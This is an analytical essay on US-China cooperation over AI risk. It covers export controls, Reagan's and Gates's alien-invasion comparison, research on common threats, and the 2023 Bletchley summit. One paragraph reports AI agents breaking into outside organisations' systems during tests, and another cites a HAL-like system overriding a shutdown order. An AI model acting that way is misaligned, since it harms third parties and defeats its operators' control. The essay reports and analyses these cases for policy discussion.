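# Great-power cooperation on AI risk: the alien-invasion comparison and the record of AI summits

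## What the great powers are being asked to agree on

Great-power cooperation on AI risk is the effort by rival states, above all the United States and China, to agree on ways to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments have discussed the subject at a series of summits since 2023, at the United Nations, and in direct talks between Washington and Beijing. Some people hope that a common danger will unite the rivals, as Bill Gates suggested in September 2026 when he compared AI to an alien invasion. But AI poses more than one danger, and the two governments do not have the same stake in each.

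### Three dangers that cross borders

Misuse by third parties is the most familiar danger. Criminals or terrorists use a model to do harm they could not do alone, or not as fast. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The committees were arguing for American alternatives to Chinese models, so they had a reason to pick this case. It still illustrates why one country's rules are not enough, since the model came from one country, the victims were in another, and the attacker could have been anywhere.

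Biological and chemical weapons worry governments more, but the evidence there is thinner, because researchers mostly measure what a model will answer, not what someone could build with the answer. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one such test. Scale AI, a data company, wrote 600 chemistry questions with both beneficial and harmful uses and put them to roughly 30 frontier models. The models were right about half the time, and the best about two thirds of the time. They usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. This suggests weak safeguards, but a model that gets a third of the questions wrong still falls short of a competent weapons chemist.

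Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The companies later discovered these containment failures, which were much less serious than a permanent loss of control, but the breached systems belonged to outsiders, and the next ones could be in another country. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since backed some form of slowdown, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), while neither the Trump administration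 nor Beijing seems willing to follow.

AI could cause a military accident or escalation without disobeying anyone. Armed forces use it to sift sensor data, pick out targets and advise commanders, and a commander could respond to an attack that isn't happening because a system misread a radar track. Speed makes this worse, since a government that expects its rival to react within seconds has a reason to take people out of its own decisions. A well-known false alarm happened before modern AI, in September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to think and correctly judged that the alarm was false.

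The rivals' interests overlap most on misuse and loss of control. Neither government gains when a gang uses a capable model to rob banks or when a company loses control of its agents. Their interests overlap less on military AI, since each army wants to be stronger than the other, but neither side wants a war it did not choose.

### Compute, export controls and open-weight models

Much of the argument about agreements concerns compute, the processing done to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that DeepSeek used about 4.0 × 10²⁴, roughly a fifth as much, for its R1 model of January 2025. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, which it warns is speculative.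 Compute interests negotiators because it can be measured and because it depends on physical chips that occupy buildings and draw power, which makes it easier to limit by treaty than "intelligence".

The two countries are also already in conflict over chips. The United States uses export controls, which are government limits on selling or renting advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to other countries, to hold China back. The controls appear to be having an effect. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese compute is limited by the supply of advanced chips and memory, and that China's plentiful electricity cannot make up for the shortage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT chip performs 2 quadrillion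 low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia rates its Rubin R200 at 50 quadrillion for running models. Chinese companies made up for part of the shortage by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, until the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals.

Beijing sees this as an attempt to hold back a competitor. Chinese officials accuse Washington of suppressing their companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Washington objects to distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from US models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Each side therefore brings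 a complaint about trade or theft to any safety talks.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, are public, so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model through an interface, where it can refuse requests and cut off abusers. Developers lose that control when they release the weights. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), noted in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that people who run such a model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. Governments cannot recall the copies either. The delay before a dangerous ability becomes downloadable is also short. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

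Most American frontier models are closed, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheap open ones. A rule against publishing the weights of the most capable models would therefore mainly restrict China. A cap on training compute would restrict American companies first, since they train the largest models. Chinese officials might reasonably object that such a cap would also keep China in second place. It is hard to think of a limit that would burden both sides equally.

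### Who would have to agree

Agreement between the United States and China matters most because their companies build nearly all the models in question. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and The Korea Times names Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba as the main Chinese challengers. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

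In the latest estimate, which Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The magazine forecasts that the gap may grow to nine months as chip rentals and distillation become harder.

A gap in months needs some explaining, since nobody can observe it directly. CAISI (2026) published its method in May with an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It borrowed a technique from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

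p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the actual results, then plotted each model's ability against its release date. The lag is the time between the release of an American model with a given ability and the release of a Chinese model that matches it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5, which was eight months old, was the closest match for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

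DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The estimates differ mostly because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. DeepSeek picked which results to report, while CAISI fixed its list of tests beforehand and included non-public tasks, which developers cannot train for. Epoch AI, a private body, arrives at a figure similar to CAISI's, which a suspicious reader might otherwise discount because CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals.

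Other headlines put the countries almost level. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October 2026 that the top Chinese models were 3 per cent behind on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because when strong models all get most of a test right, their scores are close even if months of progress separate them. The 3 per cent gap was between scores of 81.1 and 83.4, and only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese.

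The gap looks narrower in hacking than in general ability, though the evidence on hacking is less settled. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. But Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that when British and American testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, it scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2. The House committees assert that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Their main example is a Z.ai model that reportedly equals an American one judged too dangerous for general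 release five months earlier, which puts the lag at about five months, within AISI's four-to-seven-month range.

CAISI's comparison covers only released models, so the gap between unreleased models could be larger or smaller. The figure still matters to diplomacy because it is a rough measure of how long American companies could pause development before losing their lead if Chinese companies kept going.

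Four other powers have smaller roles. The United Kingdom hosted the first AI safety summit, and its AISI is one of the most experienced government testers. The European Union has no frontier developer, but its AI Act, a binding law in force since 2024, applies to American and Chinese companies that want to sell there. Russia is also behind in building models and matters mainly to the military danger, because of its nuclear arsenal and its veto in the UN Security Council. India hosted the 2026 summit and has tried to speak for the many countries that will use AI built by others.

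### The ladder of possible agreements

An agreement on AI risk could be anything from a joint statement of concern to a deal that allows inspectors into data centres. Stronger agreements generally require the parties to give up or reveal more.

| Rung | What the parties do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | State a common view that binds no one in law | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
| Voluntary commitment | Make a specific promise, with no legal penalty for breaking it | AI companies' commitments at Seoul, 2024 |
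| Incident channel | Keep open a line for warning each other of a serious AI accident or attack | US-China channel, announced in September 2026 |
| Shared testing standards | Test models by the same methods, so that each can use the other's results | British-American test of Kimi K3, 2026 |
| Binding limits with verification | Accept legal limits and let the others check compliance | None for AI; for missiles, the US-Soviet treaty of 1987 |

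The example of shared testing makes cooperation between the great powers look further along than it is, since it involved two allies examining a rival's model. It would be much harder for the United States and China to test by common rules, because a good test of hacking ability contains knowledge that each would rather keep from the other.

States need not start with the weakest commitments, and people disagree about how much those are worth. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". She thought it would be enough for the two leaders to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, since that would give their officials room to work. Others worry that leaders who have signed a declaration can claim to have acted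 and then do nothing more.

Four questions help establish from the record which of these happened in a given case: who signed, what they promised, what anyone could check, and what the signatories did afterwards. In August 2026, for example, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The company promised a delay and some further safety work, and no government joined the promise. Outsiders could check the delay but had no comparable way to judge the safety work. By November, the House committees were describing the weights of Z.ai's newest model as public and said that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in compute.

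## The alien-invasion comparison, from Reagan and Gorbachev to Bill Gates

Ronald Reagan liked to imagine that an attack from outer space would make the Cold War look petty. He raised the idea with Soviet leaders in Geneva in November 1985 and was still repeating it in 1988. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates revived the comparison in September 2026, with AI as the invader. Later accounts have embellished the Geneva story, and the only source for its best-known detail, a promise of mutual help, is one man's memory.

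### What Reagan told the Soviets

Reagan first met Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, on 19 November 1985. American officials wrote up nine of their conversations over two days, which *Memorandum of Conversation* (Matlock, 1985) lists as three private meetings, four larger sessions and two dinners.

Reagan brought up aliens at dinner on the first evening, as two State Department interpreters recorded in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985). Replying to a toast by Gorbachev, he repeated what he had been telling Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, who was sitting next to him. If people found out that an alien life form was approaching on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth, he said, "that knowledge would unite all the peoples of the world". (The comet passed closest to the Sun the following February.) The interpreters noted no answer from Gorbachev.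 Their record of the next night's dinner, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), contains no mention of aliens.

Two weeks later Reagan gave a different account to pupils at Fallston High School in Maryland. According to the Reagan Library transcript (1985), he said he had told Gorbachev in one of their private discussions that their task would be easy if another species threatened the world: "We'd forget all the little local differences that we have between our countries". He added that they couldn't wait for aliens to arrive and would have to reach that realisation by themselves.

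Gorbachev replied in public on 16 February 1987, in a speech at the Kremlin to a forum on nuclear disarmament (Gorbachev 1987, *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee*). He recalled Reagan's claim that the two countries would unite to repel extraterrestrials. He said he would not dispute the hypothesis, though "it may be premature to worry about such an invasion". He thought the nuclear threat more urgent, and warned that no roof "on earth or in space" would protect anyone from a nuclear storm.

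The remark about a roof in space was aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned shield against missiles. Reagan had told the Fallston pupils, a few minutes before he mentioned aliens, that he could never negotiate the shield away. Gorbachev thought it would start an arms race in space. So the two men already acknowledged a shared threat that could kill most of their citizens, but they still disagreed about what to do.

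Reagan changed the point of the story in his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 1987. He wondered again how fast the world's differences would vanish in the face of an alien threat, then asked, "is not an alien force already among us?", by which he meant war (Reagan Library, 1987). By then the US and Soviet governments had agreed in principle to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles. *Reagan's Nuclear Arms Analogy Loses Chicagoans in the Heavens*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he told the story again in Chicago in May 1988, when someone asked him about the most important need in international relations.

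The best-known version dates from 2009, when Gorbachev appeared on television with George Shultz, Reagan's former secretary of state. Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War* reprints the exchange. Gorbachev said that during a private talk in a house by the lake, Reagan suddenly asked him whether the Soviets would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev remembered answering, "No doubt about it," and Reagan saying the same in return.

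Reagan's mention of the idea in Geneva is well documented, since the dinner record dates from the time and Gorbachev confirmed the gist 15 months later. A private conversation is also likely, because Reagan described one within two weeks and Gorbachev remembered one independently, or at least much later. The evidence for a mutual promise is weaker. Gorbachev told that story for laughs 24 years after the event, and in his 1987 account Reagan had made a prediction and Gorbachev had pledged nothing. Even if they did make the promise, it was easy to make because neither expected to have to keep it.

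### Gates at Telluride

Gates was pessimistic about cooperation only days before he made the comparison. On 26 August 2026 he published a nearly 6,000-word essay on AI. *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* (Wright, 2026) reports his view that the transition would be among the most turbulent times in history. Gates wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but didn't expect one because the geopolitical and economic incentives against it were too strong. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* quotes the passage.

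On 5 September Gates joined a panel at the Telluride Film Festival in Colorado with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology. The Los Angeles Times' *AI anxiety comes to Telluride, with Bill Gates sounding the alarm* reports that Gates brought up films in which aliens arrive and China and the United States suddenly cooperate. "Well, believe me, the aliens are here," he said. The International Business Times' *Bill Gates Says 'The Aliens Are Here,' Urges US-China Cooperation* quotes him at greater length, and there he describes the aliens as "a foreign intelligence with a different set of motivations that we can't even understand".

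Harris replied that people are making these aliens themselves, and Gates nodded. This is a serious objection, though Harris was on the same side and had called earlier that day for a pause in frontier AI development.

Gates also suggested a joint limit on AI. According to the International Business Times, he argued that the two countries could hold the technology at about its present level. He thought China had a motive to do so, since it "does not want cyberattacks, bioattacks or loss of control".

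Such a limit would require someone to define the present level of ability and decide when models could safely go beyond it. Because Chinese models trail American ones, a ceiling on ability would stop American companies at once, while Chinese companies could keep improving until they reached it. Washington would therefore be giving up its lead. A freeze on all training would preserve that lead, but Beijing would object to it.

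Raskin proposed a different way to get a deal, by appealing to Donald Trump's wish for a Nobel Peace Prize. Gates called this "smart". He may be right, but in the films the alien threat is enough to make people fight without a prize.

Gates repeated the comparison to Reuters later that month. He said he had spoken to Trump about his concerns and was trying to meet Xi Jinping, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bill Gates compares AI to alien intelligence in movies*.

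### The argument and its premises

Neither Reagan nor Gates set out his reasoning as an argument, but the films they had in mind depend on four assumptions:

1. The threat is external. Neither rival made it and neither can be blamed for it.
2. It is common. It endangers both, and to a similar degree.
3. It is visible. Both can see it coming and agree on what they see.
4. It is useless as a weapon. Neither can turn it against the other.

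If all four are true, governments would need little diplomacy to cooperate, because each would fight the invader to protect itself and would welcome any help.

Unlike alien invaders, AI is built by American and Chinese companies, which profit from it and compete to build more, and their governments count it as national strength. Someone can therefore be blamed for every accident. If aliens attacked Shanghai, Washington would sympathize, but if an American company's runaway agents did, Beijing would demand compensation or take harsher action.

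Gates's phrase about motivations we can't understand suggests a narrower claim, that AI is alien in how it behaves. He compared current systems to HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which might consider an order to shut down and decide that other instructions outweighed it. A system that ignored its operators would act independently of both governments' wishes. But this applies only to loss of control, and the two governments argue mostly about AI that follows its operators' instructions.

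The claim that AI poses a common danger has better support. In spring 2026, two Chinese researchers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, took part in a discussion on Capitol Hill about AI risks that no country can manage alone, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, agrees that both countries want to keep certain dangerous capabilities out of circulation, but he doubts that this is what motivates Beijing. The International Business Times quotes him as saying that China's priorities are "primarily driven by the risks of falling further behind the United States". McGuire negotiated for the United States, and a Chinese official could say much the same about Washington's wish to stay ahead. Even if both governments fear the same accident, they may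 be more worried about each other.

The danger is much harder to see than a spaceship. OpenAI learned only afterwards that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an outside government would have had even less information. There is also no agreed estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are. At Telluride the moderator, the filmmaker Joshua Oppenheimer, read out ChatGPT's estimate of a 5 to 10 per cent chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control. That figure is a chatbot's guess, and a government that preferred to keep building AI could easily find a lower one.

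The comparison fails most clearly because AI is useful to rival countries. It helps armies pick targets, spies break into networks and companies take business from foreign competitors. Even real invaders can be useful to one side of a quarrel. Hernán Cortés's arrival in Mexico in 1519 may be the nearest thing in human history to an alien landing. The people of Tlaxcala fought the Spaniards at first, then joined them against their old enemies, the Aztecs, and sent thousands of men to the siege of the Aztec capital. A government that thinks it can control advanced AI is similarly tempted to use it against its rivals.

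A defender of Gates could concede nearly all of this and keep the conclusion. Nuclear weapons, like AI, were built and valued by the rivals themselves, yet Reagan and Gorbachev declared together in Geneva that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed a treaty to destroy some of their missiles. Harris's objection can even support Gates, because governments can order companies to stop training a model, while they could not order an alien fleet to turn back. A system that has escaped control is also no use to whoever built it. On this reading, Gates's conclusion requires only that both governments would be worse off if a certain kind of AI existed and that together they could prevent it.

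I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it replaces the films with arms control.

Cooperation in the films is sudden and wholehearted, but the missile treaty took years of bargaining between governments that still distrusted each other. It covered only part of their arsenals.

### Whether a common threat unites rivals

The best-known experiment on the subject took place at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, in 1954. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought in 22 boys aged about 11, who were strangers to one another and came from similar white, Protestant, middle-class homes. The staff divided them into two groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept the groups apart for the first week. They then held a tournament with prizes only for the winners. Within days the groups were burning each other's flags and raiding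 each other's cabins.

Sherif first brought the groups together for meals and films, but they threw food at each other. He then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, and both groups searched for the blockage. They pooled their money to hire a film. When a truck that was to fetch food would not start, both groups pulled it with the rope from their tug-of-war. At the end of the tournament, 6.4 per cent of the friends the Rattlers named were Eagles, and 7.5 per cent of the friends the Eagles named were Rattlers. After the joint tasks, the figures were 36.4 and 23.2 per cent.

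Robbers Cave involved no common enemy, apart from imaginary vandals whom the staff blamed for the water failure, though people sometimes cite it as proof that a common enemy unites rivals. Sherif had tried a common enemy at an earlier camp, in 1949, where boys from both groups played as one team against outsiders, and hostility fell for a while. He avoided the method in 1954 because he thought it merely replaced a small conflict with a bigger one. His results are therefore better evidence that shared practical work unites rivals than that shared fear does.

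Later critics have weakened even that. Gina Perry, a historian of psychology, describes in *The Lost Boys* (2018) a 1953 attempt that Sherif abandoned. Those boys had made friends before the staff separated them, and when the staff tried to provoke a fight, the boys suspected the adults and refused. Michael Billig, a social psychologist, pointed out in 1976 that the staff were a third group at the camp, and the most powerful one, because they could start the tournament and cut off the water. Washington and Beijing have no such authority above them. The study also had only one pair of groups and no comparison camp, and the groups' feud was about a week old.

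Research on larger groups suggests that a common enemy unites them only under certain conditions. Arthur Stein, a political scientist, reviewed the literature in 1976 and concluded that an outside threat binds a group together if it affects all the members, if acting together would help, and if the group already has some cohesion and capable leadership. Countries at war often meet those conditions, but a pair of rival countries lacks the cohesion and leadership.

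An outside threat does not reliably unite people even within one country. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Rachel Myrick studied congressional speeches and opinion polls, and ran a survey experiment that stressed the military threat from China. She found little sign that foreign threats reduce hostility between Republicans and Democrats. Americans tended to respond to the threat along existing party lines.

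In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more when a danger is likely and they know what it takes to avert it. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds the students could pay into a common fund, and a group that collected €120 was safe. If it fell short, its members risked losing whatever they had kept. When the risk was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent, one of ten did, and at 10 per cent none did. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg later found that cooperation collapses when players don't know how much they must contribute to avoid the disaster. Governments dealing with AI face the same problem because nobody knows how much restraint would be enough. The players were also students with no reason to dislike each other, unlike rival governments.

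The United States and the Soviet Union once had a common enemy in Germany. They fought it together from 1941, and the Americans sent the Soviets about $11 billion worth of supplies. But the Soviet Union had started the war with a pact with Hitler, and changed sides only when he invaded. The Americans kept the atomic bomb secret from their ally, whose spies stole the plans. By 1948 the two were confronting each other over Berlin. An opinion piece in the Concord Monitor raises this objection to Reagan's idea and questions whether the new friendship would have lasted once the aliens were gone. The bomb is the more worrying precedent for AI, because the allies competed over the decisive technology while they were still fighting their common enemy.

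How each side talks about the other may also affect what its public will accept. In the 1980s the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross described a plan for deep nuclear cuts to passers-by in California. Of those told it came from Reagan, 90 per cent thought it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 44 per cent of those told it came from Gorbachev. Americans would presumably react the same way to a joint limit on AI if Xi proposed it.

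Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, applies a similar point to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called for slower AI development in September 2026 while describing China as a grave danger. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against common threats. He doesn't name the study, and he concedes that it concerned the public, not the leaders who decide. Reagan is a counterexample, since he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the missile treaty with it in 1987. Harsh words make it harder to win support for a deal, though a leader known for toughness may have less trouble doing so.

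### Smallpox and Covid-19

Disease is the closest real equivalent to the invader in the films, and the great powers have responded to it in very different ways. In the 1960s smallpox infected more than ten million people a year and killed about two million. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed in 1958 that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine over the next two decades. Donald Henderson, an American, ran the intensified campaign that began in 1967, and the United States supplied money and experts. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign continued through the Vietnam War and several other confrontations between the United States and the Soviet Union, its two main backers.

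Covid-19 drove the United States and China further apart. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". The UN Security Council did not back a global ceasefire for the pandemic until July, largely because Washington and Beijing could not agree on whether to mention the World Health Organization. Trump announced that the United States would leave the organisation. Scientists cooperated better at first, and a Chinese team published the virus's genome in January 2020, which let companies elsewhere begin designing vaccines within days. But Beijing later withheld data on the first cases from foreign investigators.

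Differences between the diseases explain more than the poor relations between the two countries do, since American-Soviet relations in the 1960s were hardly better. Smallpox was ancient, so nobody was blamed for it. Its rash made cases easy to find, it had no animal hosts, and a cheap vaccine gave years of protection. Both superpowers had already eliminated it at home, so neither was losing votes or prestige over it, and both would save money on vaccination once it was gone. Covid-19 was new and had begun in one of the rival countries, so politicians on both sides could gain by blaming the other. It also spread through people without symptoms. There was no vaccine in the first months, and when vaccines arrived, governments competed to get them first and to give them away for influence.

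AI resembles Covid-19 in most of these respects. A serious accident would probably start in one of the two countries, outsiders might not see it spreading, and the companies best placed to supply a remedy would be competitors. AI safety also has no equivalent of the smallpox vaccine, which was cheap, was known to work and gave no military advantage to the country receiving it. Some smaller problems may be more like smallpox, such as a flaw in software that banks in both countries use, because each side gains if the other fixes it.

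Smallpox could also be used as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet military kept a stockpile of about 20 tons of the virus. By his account, the programme ran alongside the eradication campaign, and the campaign's success made the weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating their people. The WHO's teams were looking for patients and had no right to search military laboratories. Governments could likewise share methods for preventing AI accidents in good faith while their armed forces developed the same technology in secret.

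## The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023

Britain hosted the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT was released. The summit was an attempt to agree on the dangers of AI before they had done much harm. About 150 people, including ministers, company heads and researchers, met at Bletchley Park, the country house where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes in the Second World War.

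### Why Britain called it, and the dispute over China

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had agreed with Joe Biden in June to host the summit, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). In a speech at the Royal Society a week before it opened, Sunak said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He said that only the developers were testing for these dangers, and he did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework". But he did not want to rush to regulate them, because he doubted that governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Britain would instead build a public body to test models, and the summit would try to produce the first international statement on the risks.

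Sunak had commercial reasons too. He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", as LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* reports, and he told the Royal Society that leading in safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed in September that Britain had invited China, a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied (HuffPost UK). *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) describes the row that followed in Sunak's party. Truss, his predecessor, asked him to cancel the invitation and said no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything it agreed. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, saw the invitation as appeasement. Bob Seely, who had also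 pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, broadly welcomed it because he did not want to shut China out before talks had started. Sunak replied that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading powers.

The United States sent its vice president, Kamala Harris, and its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

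Raimondo and Wu shared the stage at the opening session, two weeks after her department had tightened its controls on chip exports to China. Wu told the audience that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took this as a reference to the controls, according to *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023). Wu also defended the open release of models and offered to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides", as NBC DFW reported.

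### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Ukraine. Russia was not on the guest list and did not sign. New Zealand, which was on the list, joined in October 2024.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on the UK government's website, focuses on general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It says that people may deliberately misuse these models, or that there may be "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is diplomatic language for loss of control. Its best-known sentence warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories were especially concerned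 about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The Bletchley Declaration did not estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe or mention extinction, though Sunak had quoted a warning about extinction the week before. It also left out military AI, on which American and Chinese interests overlap less than on misuse and loss of control.

The declaration requires no specific action. The governments "resolve" to identify and understand the risks and to act "as appropriate", and each will make policy to suit its "national circumstances". They encourage companies to be open about their safety plans as far as the context makes appropriate. They also promise to support a network of safety research and look forward to meeting again in 2024, the only item with a date. A country could honour the whole text without passing a law or delaying a model, so it is hard to see how China could have broken its commitments,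 as Truss had predicted it would.

Sunak (2023) said in his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, that events had proved wrong both those who wanted to exclude China and those who thought it would never agree. He was right that China would sign, but the declaration committed it to very little.

Outside experts disagreed about what the joint signature meant for relations between the two powers, whose presidents met two weeks later. Drexel told Henshall that the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI, and that American diplomats often complained that China put the rivalry ahead of shared problems such as climate change. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought rivals could still cooperate where their interests aligned, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of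 1968. That treaty is an encouraging precedent for keeping dangerous models away from third parties, but a weaker one for restraint by the rivals themselves, because both superpowers kept building nuclear weapons after signing it.

### Testing before release and the two institutes

On the second day Sunak gathered a smaller group and announced an agreement to test new models before their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participating governments as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

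The governments planned to build up their own testing capacity, work towards common methods and share results with other countries where they could do so safely. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The statement does not specify which results would make a model too dangerous to release or how long the testers would have, and it gives nobody the power to delay a release.

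No Chinese company or ministry appears on the list. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) counts China among the signatories of the testing commitment, but the official statement contradicts this, as does Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, which reports that China did not back the commitment. The Chinese ministry declined to explain why.

Wu may nevertheless have attended the senior meeting. His ministry said the next day that he had, although Britain had not listed him and he was missing from the group photograph. A British spokesperson would not comment. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join. It is unclear whether Beijing turned the arrangement down or never received a serious offer. Either way, China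 joined the agreement that contained no testing but not the one on testing.

The testing depended on two new government bodies. Sunak had announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in his Royal Society speech. It built on a £100 million taskforce, and its first task was to prepare for the models due in 2024. Harris announced an American institute on 1 November, as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* notes, and it became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in Raimondo's department. Neither institute was a regulator. Both later joined a wider network, and they still exist under new names, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

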